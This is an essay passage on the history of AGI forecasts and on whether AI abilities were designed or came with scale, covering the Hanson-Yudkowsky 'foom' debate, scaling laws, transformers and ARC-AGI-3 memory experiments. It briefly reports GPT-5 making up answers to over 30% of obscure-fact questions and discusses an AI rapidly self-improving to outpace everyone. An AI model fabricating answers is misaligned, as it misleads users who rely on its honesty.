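| Operations a second needed | $1,000 buys it, doubling yearly | $1,000 buys it, doubling every two years | $1 million buys it, doubling yearly |
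|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2013 | 2017 | 2003 |
| 100 trillion | 2017 | 2023 | 2007 |
| 10,000 trillion | 2023 | 2037 | 2013 |

A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power shifts the forecast date for matching it by ten years if computing power doubles yearly, and by twenty if it doubles every two years. This made such forecasts look more reliable than the neuroscience behind them. It also explains why Hall could write in 2006 that a corporation with a million dollars already had enough computing power for a cleverly designed AI and only needed to know how to program it.

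The hardware did arrive, but it costs far more than $1,000. One Nvidia B200 chip does about 2,250 trillion simple operations a second, so five of them exceed Kurzweil's figure.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed that hardware was a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and estimated how fast both hardware and software were improving. The price-performance of processors was doubling about every year, while the productivity of software development took about six years to double. Over thirty years, price-performance would double 30 times, a billionfold improvement, while software productivity would double five times, a 32-fold improvement. By these estimates, design was likely to become scarcer than computing power.

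Kurzweil's solution was to copy the brain's design. He expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and pointed to the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Speech recognition software that used Watts's models could pick out one speaker against background noise, which no earlier system had managed. Kurzweil's large estimate of the computing power needed was partly based on running a design that he hoped neuroscientists would supply. He also allowed some time for the software, expecting a machine that could pass the Turing test in 2029, six years after the date in the table when $1,000 would buy the hardware.

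Yudkowsky was at the other extreme. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his predictions, he thought the right set of subsystems mattered most, and roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If we extend Hall's price curve, a $1,000 computer did about a quarter of a trillion operations a second in 2008. Kurzweil's requirement was 40,000 times that, and about 160 million times what a $1,000 computer did in 1996.

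In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky compared his laptop, which he said ran at around two billion cycles a second, with his brain, which he put at about two hundred (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*). The comparison is fair for tasks where each step has to wait for the one before, but the brain's neurons all work at once. With Moravec's figure of 40 billion neurons, 200 cycles a second each comes to 8 trillion a second, 4,000 times the laptop's rate.

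### What Webmind built

Goertzel's company Webmind tested the case for design on a larger scale than most. Its history also shows how hard it is to separate a shortage of good design from a shortage of computing power.

Goertzel's theory was that a mind is a network of simple programs that find patterns in one another. He first tried it in 1994, and nothing interesting happened. Goertzel explained in *Digital Intuition* (2001) that this was partly because the programming language he used could support only a small network. The 1997 version was larger, with nodes for concepts, links for the relationships between them, and agents that wandered along the links and added new ones. It soon found correlations between trends in the news and movements in financial markets.

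In late summer 1998 the team stopped expecting one small set of parts to do everything and divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, categorisation, evolutionary learning, numerical analysis and motivation. Goertzel still believed that the uniform network could be a mind in principle, but "not a plausibly efficient one". The network would not work with the processing power and memory the company could get.

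So one of the most ambitious many-function designs of its time was partly a way of coping with slow computers. With a million times as much computing power, the team might not have built all those modules, at least not so soon. This supports the modest reading of the case for supporting functions, that a mind needs them to work within limited memory and time.

The modules were running in a single network by mid-1999, but the core program wasn't designed to support them, and the engineers were rewriting it until early 2000. The system failed to learn language from unlabelled text, so the team turned to collections of sentences that linguists had already analysed, and to "Baby Webmind", a version that would learn what words meant by handling files and folders alongside people in a simple simulated world. By the end of 2000, Goertzel thought he could go through any psychology textbook and explain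 how the design accounted for every aspect of mind it covered.

Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to include all the modules. It had millions of nodes, billions of links and dozens of kinds of processing. It was too slow for most products, used too much memory, and had hundreds of parameters that affected one another. Tuning them took many runs, which was impractical on such a slow system, and the programmers often had to tune and debug it at the same time.

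Goertzel estimated that "in theory" the team had written 85 to 90% of the code required for real AI. He expected three to six months of redesign to make the system several orders of magnitude faster. The schedule called for an intelligent conversational program in autumn 2002 and, by December 2003, a version that could analyse and optimise its own source code. By the time he published these dates, the company was filing for bankruptcy and several dozen of the AI staff were working unpaid.

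Webmind showed that about 45 people could write a module for every function on a long list and get the modules to run together. It didn't show whether the combination was intelligent. Goertzel acknowledged that, for efficiency reasons, the team had been unable to test all the processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations, and the whole design depended on the results of those tests. The percentage of code written doesn't settle the question either, since the remaining work was mostly testing, tuning and teaching, the stages at which a bad design would become apparent.

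The company's products are slight evidence against the value of integration. It ended up building both its market predictor and its text classifier without the full engine, because simpler programs worked reasonably well and were easier to tune. We would expect this whether integration is worthwhile only on harder tasks or not at all.

Goertzel also thought hardware mattered. In April 2001 he said that computers had, for the first time, become "barely adequate" for a comprehensive AI system. He thought AI theorists had adapted too well to the era of weak computers by splitting the mind into small problems that would fit on them. This is close to Moravec's complaint, but Goertzel concluded that the next step was a better design.

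His forecasts moved more slowly after Webmind. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and by 2009 he was saying that seven years were left. He also said it would take ten years if people really tried, a condition that makes the forecast very hard to refute.

Voss (2006), the entrepreneur who wanted a small core that would learn everything else, made the boldest claim on the design side, that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. He was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six years for itself. Both deadlines, 2016 and 2012, passed without it. If Voss had been right about the technology, a small team with the right plan should have had a good chance. The simplest explanation is that some fundamental technology was still missing, though Voss might instead have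 had the wrong plan or too little computing power.

One candidate is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It could count as a fundamental invention or as a clever rearrangement of older parts. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this kind of distinction for much of late 2008.

### Many small insights or a few big ones

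*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they debated, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Whether that could happen depends partly on what AI lacks. If it lacks a few deep insights, one team or machine might find them all and pull far ahead, but that is unlikely if it lacks thousands of small insights and a vast amount of knowledge.

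Hanson, an economist, began by imagining a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He understood what was coming years before almost anyone else. Yet the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen modern software, because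 most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked what he called recursivity, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. A mouse makes a programmer a bit faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the system that does the rewriting. This difference helps the AI only if large improvements are within its reach, which was the point in dispute.

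Hanson's term for the crux was "lumpy design". The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more the best competitor will differ from the rest. Suppose each team makes independent design choices, with an even chance of getting each one right, and its quality is the number it gets right. With four choices, one team in 16 gets them all right and is twice as good as the average. With 10,000 choices, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so even a team three standard deviations above the average, a level about one in 740 teams reach, is only 3% better.

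They also disagreed about knowledge, with Cyc as the test case. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from his earlier program EURISKO that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He also concluded that people would have to type in common sense until the machine knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and admired how much knowledge Lenat's team had collected.

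Yudkowsky thought most of it was bogus. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his proposed test, which is to replace every English word in the system with a random label and see what it can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, because its moves don't depend on what programmers call the pieces. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check a few simple sets of axioms, but would contain no knowledge of the real world. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

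Hanson still held the general view. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the 2011 debate, he expected the broad abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and only in small part from better architecture. He cited IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which he thought had won by combining many small contributions. Yudkowsky answered that people could build up the knowledge that lets them outcompete every other species only because they have the right architecture, and that animals without it can't compete, however much time they have had.

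Both could be right, since a mind is useless without both knowledge and the ability to absorb it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson further replied that he read the research on human uniqueness as suggesting that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in architecture. If so, the human case is weak evidence for a single missing insight.

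The common description of this debate as hardware against software leaves out most of it, because Cyc's facts and Yudkowsky's subsystems are both software. Someone who believes that computers are fast enough and only the software is missing could still side with Lenat, who wanted more knowledge, with Yudkowsky, who wanted better mechanisms, or with Voss, who thought a good core would pick up the knowledge by itself. Believing in computing power doesn't settle the debate either. Hanson thought whole brain emulations, which are scanned human brains running on computers, were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI. An emulation needs an enormous amount of computing and excellent scanners, but its builders could copy a design they don't understand.

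The table shows what each person thought was in shortest supply, and what else they said that complicates it.

| Who | Main shortage | Complication | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1977 | Computing power | Expected faster machines to improve designs too | About 1987 |
| Kurzweil, early 2000s | Computing power and detailed models of the brain | On his figures, software improves far more slowly than hardware | 2029 |
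| Lenat | Knowledge | Expected the machine to learn for itself once it knew enough | None |
| Goertzel, 2001 | An integrated design | Chose separate modules partly because computers were slow | 2002 |
| Voss, 2006 | Assembly of existing pieces | Expected the machine to acquire its own knowledge | Before 2016 |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A few deep insights into design | Couldn't rule out a large project that used huge amounts of hardware | No particular decade |
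| Hanson, 2008–2011 | Many small insights, knowledge and computing power | Thought emulation might bypass the problem of design | Probably this century |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Yudkowsky was closer to right about Cyc and Hanson about computing power, since progress in the 2010s relied on far more of it than Yudkowsky had thought necessary. It also credits Hanson with expecting AI designs to converge on a standard, as most technologies do. The architectures presented at AGI conferences were so varied that Yudkowsky had found it very hard to imagine any two of them exchanging what they had learned.

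Not everyone accepted this scoring. One commenter argued that Hanson's view implied a lot of custom engineering for each skill, which isn't how neural networks turned out. Another asked whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from modern chips or from modern papers on how to build language models, and chose the papers because people who know what to build can buy or make more computers. Others replied that a model small enough for an old desktop is much less capable, and that training it takes far more computing than running it. The thought experiment is hard to settle because the papers report experiments that nobody could have run on 2008 machines.

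### What AGI researchers thought was missing

At the end of the 2006 AGI workshop, eight attendees discussed the bottlenecks to AGI and how soon it would come. *Panel Discussion* (Franklin, de Garis et al., 2006) records the exchange, lightly edited by the speakers. Besides Franklin and de Garis, they were Sam Adams, Eric Baum, Pei Wang, Steve Grand, Ben Goertzel and Phil Goetz.

A blogger who watched the video listed the obstacles the panellists mentioned in *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?*: too little funding, too few researchers, cumbersome programming languages, and no shared vocabulary. The panellists also worried that work on toy problems wasn't compelling enough for investors, and that a system whose intelligence is supposed to emerge from the whole is hard to test in stages. Some admitted they didn't know what the goal was. Their predicted dates for artificial general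 intelligence ranged from within the next decade to the end of the century.

Slow computers aren't on the list. The viewer's summary may have left them out. De Garis had spent years building special hardware, so it would be surprising if nobody raised the subject. But if the summary is roughly right, most of the panel thought money, people and ideas were scarcer than computing power.

Goertzel's predictions about AI research were more accurate than his predictions about the thinking machine itself. Goertzel (2007) estimated that perhaps 50 of the 2,000 people at a typical AI conference were interested in discussing human-level general intelligence, and predicted a revival of such research within 5 to 15 years. By 2022, several leading AI laboratories had declared AGI their aim.

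Three years after the workshop, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel collected opinions more systematically. *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) reports their survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the rest did research at companies or independent organisations, and the sample also included a patent attorney and an administrator at a non-profit. All but four were actively working on AI.

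Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans altogether. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident it would be reached. They also said how an extra $100 billion a year would change their answers, which technical approach would work, and whether AGI would need quantum computers.

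According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Best guesses varied widely. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post about the survey, reports that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a pass by the 2040s. Eleven expected superhuman AI by then, and nine answered "never".

The respondents agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. Some thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its strengths and fake human weaknesses to pass as a person. Another respondent expected AI to pass a third-grade exam through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

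People who attend an AGI conference are likely to be optimistic about AGI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article about the results, mentions a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". The poll's wording is more demanding, but that can hardly explain the whole difference between the two groups' answers.

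However, a later poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a gap of only ten years. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the median date for human-level AI as 2040 among people at AGI conferences and 2050 among 100 of the most-cited AI researchers. But only 29% of the most-cited group replied, and those interested in AGI may have been the most likely to reply.

Later results have supported the optimists of 2009. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute Turing tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That year falls between the median respondent's 10% and 50% dates, and within the period 10 to 20 years after the survey, which 42% of respondents had chosen, according to another blog post by one of them, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). The match between forecast and result isn't exact,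 because the organisers had told respondents who asked about the test to assume it lasted an hour, since chatbots might game a five-minute one. A third of respondents expected Nobel-quality science from AI in the 2020s, a forecast that must have seemed reckless to many readers at the time but no longer does.

An accurate date doesn't prove that the forecasters understood what was missing. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. With guesses spread so widely, somebody will be close. The AGI-09 respondents predicted the route less well than the date. A strong majority favoured integrating many methods, as Goertzel did, and no specific technique on the list had strong support from more than a few. That included neural networks, the technique later used on a large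 scale in GPT-4.5.

Their reasoning about the past was shaky too. Several respondents cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s as a well-funded effort that had failed because it followed a single paradigm. Goertzel, in 2001, had called the same project the only significant attempt to put all the pieces of a mind together, and thought it had failed because it lacked a theory. Since they disagreed about whether the project was integrated, its failure is weak evidence for or against integration.

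The list of approaches did not include using existing methods with far more computing power. The survey asked about quantum computers and about hypercomputers, hypothetical machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can, but not about larger numbers of ordinary computers. The closest question was about funding. Most respondents thought $100 billion a year would bring the milestones forward by only a few years, although a typo meant that some of them read $1 billion. Several feared that the money would slow progress by turning scholars into administrators, and many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. By the mid-2020s technology companies were spending more than $100 billion a year on AI, mostly on chips and data centres.

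## Did the functions have to be built, or did they come with scale?

Neural networks got little support from the AGI-09 respondents, but they became the main test of the competing claims. A large language model such as GPT-5 has no separate module for grammar, reasoning or common sense. Its engineers wrote a general learning program and gave it huge amounts of text and computing power. They also chose the network's design carefully, trained it further with rewards, and added software that stores notes and runs tools. So some functions could easily have come with scale while others had to be built.

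### Predicting the next token

Training begins with a single task. The network reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the passage begins "The robot carried the laundry to the" and continues "kitchen", the training program computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to "kitchen". A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7, and 1% gives 4.6. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process on other passages until it has covered billions or trillions of tokens.

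Training a network to predict the next token rewards many abilities at once, without anyone specifying them. Grammar helps it predict that a noun will follow "the", some knowledge of houses makes "kitchen" more likely than "volcano", and arithmetic helps with the token after "17 + 25 =". This training is fairly close to the education Turing wanted for his child machine, although a language model reads far more than any child.

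The transformer design made this work on a large scale. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size, so details from the start of a long document tend to be lost. A transformer keeps a separate record for each token and combines these records through a mechanism called attention. In the sentence "The robot saw the box in the hallway and went round it," for example, attention can link "it" to "box".

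1. From each token's record, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. To process "it", the network compares the query for "it" with the key of every earlier token and gets a score for each. Say "box" scores 2, "hallway" 1 and "robot" 0, and the other scores are negligible.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The weights here are 67%, 24% and 9%.
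4. It adds up the three values in those proportions and puts the result into the record for "it", which now contains mostly information about the box.

A large model does this many times in parallel, in each of dozens of layers. Training determines how the network computes queries, keys and values, so nobody programs which words matter to which.

Transformer attention only partly matches the function of the same name on AGI researchers' lists. LIDA's attention let one coalition through and held back the rest, which saved processing. A standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Helgason thought attention was necessary because processing time is limited, and the transformer's mechanism doesn't solve that problem.

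### Scaling laws and "The Bitter Lesson"

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and computing power increased. Within a wide range, the network's width and depth had little effect, but its type mattered. LSTMs made less use of distant context than transformers and predicted tokens late in a text less accurately.

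They recommended spending most of any extra computing power on bigger models. With ten times as much, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and read about 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

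loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data, because text is partly unpredictable. (Other researchers later revised the constants.) DeepMind had trained two models with roughly the same amount of computing, and the formula gives:

- Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993
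- Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, but it predicted text better and scored higher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scaling up therefore also required researchers to work out how much to increase model size and how much to increase training data. The scaling formula has no term for memory or planning. It estimates how well a model will predict text, and researchers have to test separately which abilities come with a lower loss.

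Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn a more general conclusion in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but search and learning on faster machines later did better. Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complicated, and that researchers should build only methods that can discover this complexity.

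This is a strong argument against Cyc's hand-typed facts and most of Webmind's modules, but it gives little reason to think design doesn't matter. People also have to design search and learning methods, and some learning methods perform much better than others on the same computer.

### How much came from the design?

Researchers measure the contribution of better algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new method achieves with 10 units of computing what the old one achieved with 100, the gain is 10. One influential estimate for language models put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000. The computing used in training runs grew by a factor of about ten million over about a decade. Better algorithms therefore contributed more than a third of the combined increase, counted in powers of ten.

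Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000 came from. They ran ablations, which means removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring what gets worse. In small transformers, most of the well-known refinements since 2017 saved less than half of the computing each. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a gain of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. These components were worth less together than separately, the reverse of what Goertzel expected from the parts of a mind. (They are training techniques and circuit details, though, not mental functions.)

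The larger finding was that the transformer's benefit depends on scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. With the amounts of computing typical of 2017, the gap was about 77 times. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the correction from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's for another 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the first two make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

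Given this, it seems wrong to treat design and computing power as alternatives, as the old debate did, because the design that mattered most helped little on a small computer and a great deal on a large one. A researcher who compared the two networks in 2006 would probably have seen a minor improvement and not pursued it. Moravec had complained of much the same problem with his vehicle in 1977.

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the curves would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers, and similar effort might have improved LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality, but they cite a study in which one carefully filtered collection of text gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, though most older collections were within a factor of three of one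 another.

So a function can depend on the architecture even if nobody designed it separately. Nobody designed the transformer to do geometry, but an LSTM with the same budget would have learned less of it. Clever design can also make up for size on a narrow task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% in the 2026 ARC Prize competition on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, a visual puzzle test. The best entry in the previous year's competition scored 24.03% on the private version of the test.

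### Ten abilities and a score

It is easier to check which functions the models have with a list that wasn't written around anyone's own system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and splits this into ten abilities weighted at 10% each.

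| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

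The profile of scores is more useful than the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia if the missing 10% was memory storage. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the rules about what memory a model may use during a test are also a matter of choice. Those rules matter here because a model with a notebook can score very differently from one without.

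Like the lists from the 2000s, this one has the weakness of describing people. A machine might not need all ten abilities, and GPT-5 was already useful for writing software despite scoring zero on one of them. However, the list includes most of what the AGI researchers had asked for, except emotion and a built-in self.

### Where each function came from

Language is the clearest example of a function that came from general training. Webmind's attempt to learn it from unlabelled text had failed, but the same idea worked when a transformer was trained on far more text with far more computing power.

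Perception also came from general training, on images and sound, but engineers had to change the network so that it could take them in. They often do this by cutting a picture into small patches and giving each patch a record like the ones for tokens. Vision was still a weak point in late 2025. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that on a well-known test of visual patterns, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the problems as text instead of pictures. The models could apparently do the reasoning but couldn't see the patterns well enough. But they were improving quickly. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%.

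Working memory comes mostly from the network's design. Attention gives a transformer direct access to everything in its context window, the text it can process at once. In the newest models the window can be a million tokens or more, though performance tends to get worse as it fills up. Khoja and Hiscott judged working memory to be at least as good as people's for text and clearly worse for images and sounds.

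Reasoning began with general training and improved enormously with reinforcement learning. Users had found that models solved more problems when asked to write out their steps, so companies trained models to do this. The training program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, lets it write many attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful ones more likely. OpenAI released the first such reasoning model in 2024, after GPT-4, which scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and before GPT-5, which scored 7%. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in computing for general training would have, although reasoning models also cost more to run. By November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is well beyond anything a definition based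 on educated adults would test.

Planning seems to have come the same way. A good test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 without any instructions for the player. The score for each level is roughly

(actions a capable human needed / actions the AI needed)²,

so an AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. At first every leading model scored below 1% overall, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan moves. GPT-5 had scored nothing for "adaptation",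 the ability to infer unstated rules from feedback, and these games require a lot of it, so newer models have largely closed that gap.

It is less certain that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls it a plausible cause, but Anthropic has not explained the improvement. Anthropic also knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 when it trained Opus 5. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have come from practice on similar games.

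A language model only produces tokens, so to act it needs a scaffold, the software around the trained model. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold can be very simple. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a controller starts each game, passes on prompts and restarts levels, but contains no problem-solving logic. One coding agent does all the modelling and planning and chooses every move. Even "simplification", which a designer of Webmind's generation might have made a separate module, is an extra prompt to the same agent.

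The evidence on self-monitoring is mixed. Some scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 include a tool that tests the agent's theory of the game against past moves. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provided no such tool and used a prompt of only about 30 lines, but its agent wrote one anyway. The agent replayed its recorded actions through its own simulation of the game, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong. Models have been worse at monitoring what they know. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

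General training gives a model long-term memory of facts, stored in its parameters, but memory of particular events comes almost entirely from scaffolds, because the parameters stay fixed once the model is in use. For the same reason, a model has no built-in way to learn after deployment, and whatever it seems to learn is in its context window or in files. Many scaffolds save nothing between tasks, including five of the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined. Other agents save rules or extract lessons from past sessions.

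### Taking the memory away

Researchers in the 2000s had no complete system from which to remove a function. Memory in language-model agents is easy to remove, because much of it is stored outside the network.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to work out its ideas about the game again each time. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI did its own run with two settings changed, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%. ARC Prize later tested newer models with and without these changes.

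| Model | Standard test, where the model keeps only notes it chooses | With reasoning carried over between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The parameters are the same in both columns, so the difference is due to the memory, which also made the test cheaper. At maximum effort, Astra's run cost $17,332 with its reasoning carried over and $26,098 without.

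In the two rows for GPT-6 Astra, more effort raised the score by 24 points without the carried-over reasoning but made almost no difference with it. More effort can evidently make up for some of the missing memory. This fits the idea that functions are partial substitutes better than the idea that each is indispensable, although the scores with carried-over reasoning were so close to 100% that more effort had little room to help.

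*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the role of the harness, or scaffold, in its title. With its reasoning carried over, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, while Astra scored above 98%. Astra, the better model, made much better use of a similar memory.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, distinguishes general settings available to every user from scaffolds that contain knowledge of the test. The distinction is sound. With a scaffold that researchers had made by hand for a game they knew, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Here the programmers had supplied the intelligence, much as programmers did in Franklin's IDA.

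In a cleaner experiment, Fox and colleagues tested a scaffold that logs every action, plan and resulting board and never summarises or deletes anything. The agent searches the log with ordinary programming tools, for example to find every time the score changed. The comparison agent had the same model and tools and could write its own notes, but had no log. Across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by an average of 18 percentage points. Better search tools raised the score steadily, while special tools for writing notes added little.

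PRO-LONG's memory is much simpler than LIDA's. It stores everything, with no competition over what to keep and no forgetting, and the agent retrieves material only by searching for it. This works because the agent learned in training how to write a search program on the spot. The model also judges what to look for in the storage that the scaffold provides.

The form of the memory also matters. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early agent that kept its memory as prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. A rule in prose may be wrong without anyone noticing, because a program can't run it. The later agents wrote their rules as code, ran them against the record of the game, and revised them when the results didn't match.

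As models improve, engineers also need less scaffolding. An earlier method for these games used six sets of role instructions, totaling 1,821 lines, and a 4,690-line engine that checked theories against past moves. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) replaced these with one agent, 50 lines of instructions and the general facilities of its framework, and the agent still scored 50.2% within two hours. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from scaffolds to move into the models, as writing out the steps of a problem already has. If that continues, engineers will often build a function first, and later models will acquire it in training.

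Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for tricks that hide a weakness, such as stuffing weeks of material into the context window. A searchable log is harder to dismiss because it keeps the agent's own experience, grows with use, and can be far longer than the context window. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, agents that kept their log through five successive attempts scored up to 2.2 times as high as agents without one. But the log doesn't make an agent more skilled the way practice makes a person more skilled, because the model has to find and reread the lesson each time. The zero for memory storage no longer describes what agents can do, though it is still roughly right for the network by itself.

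### Is scale alone enough?

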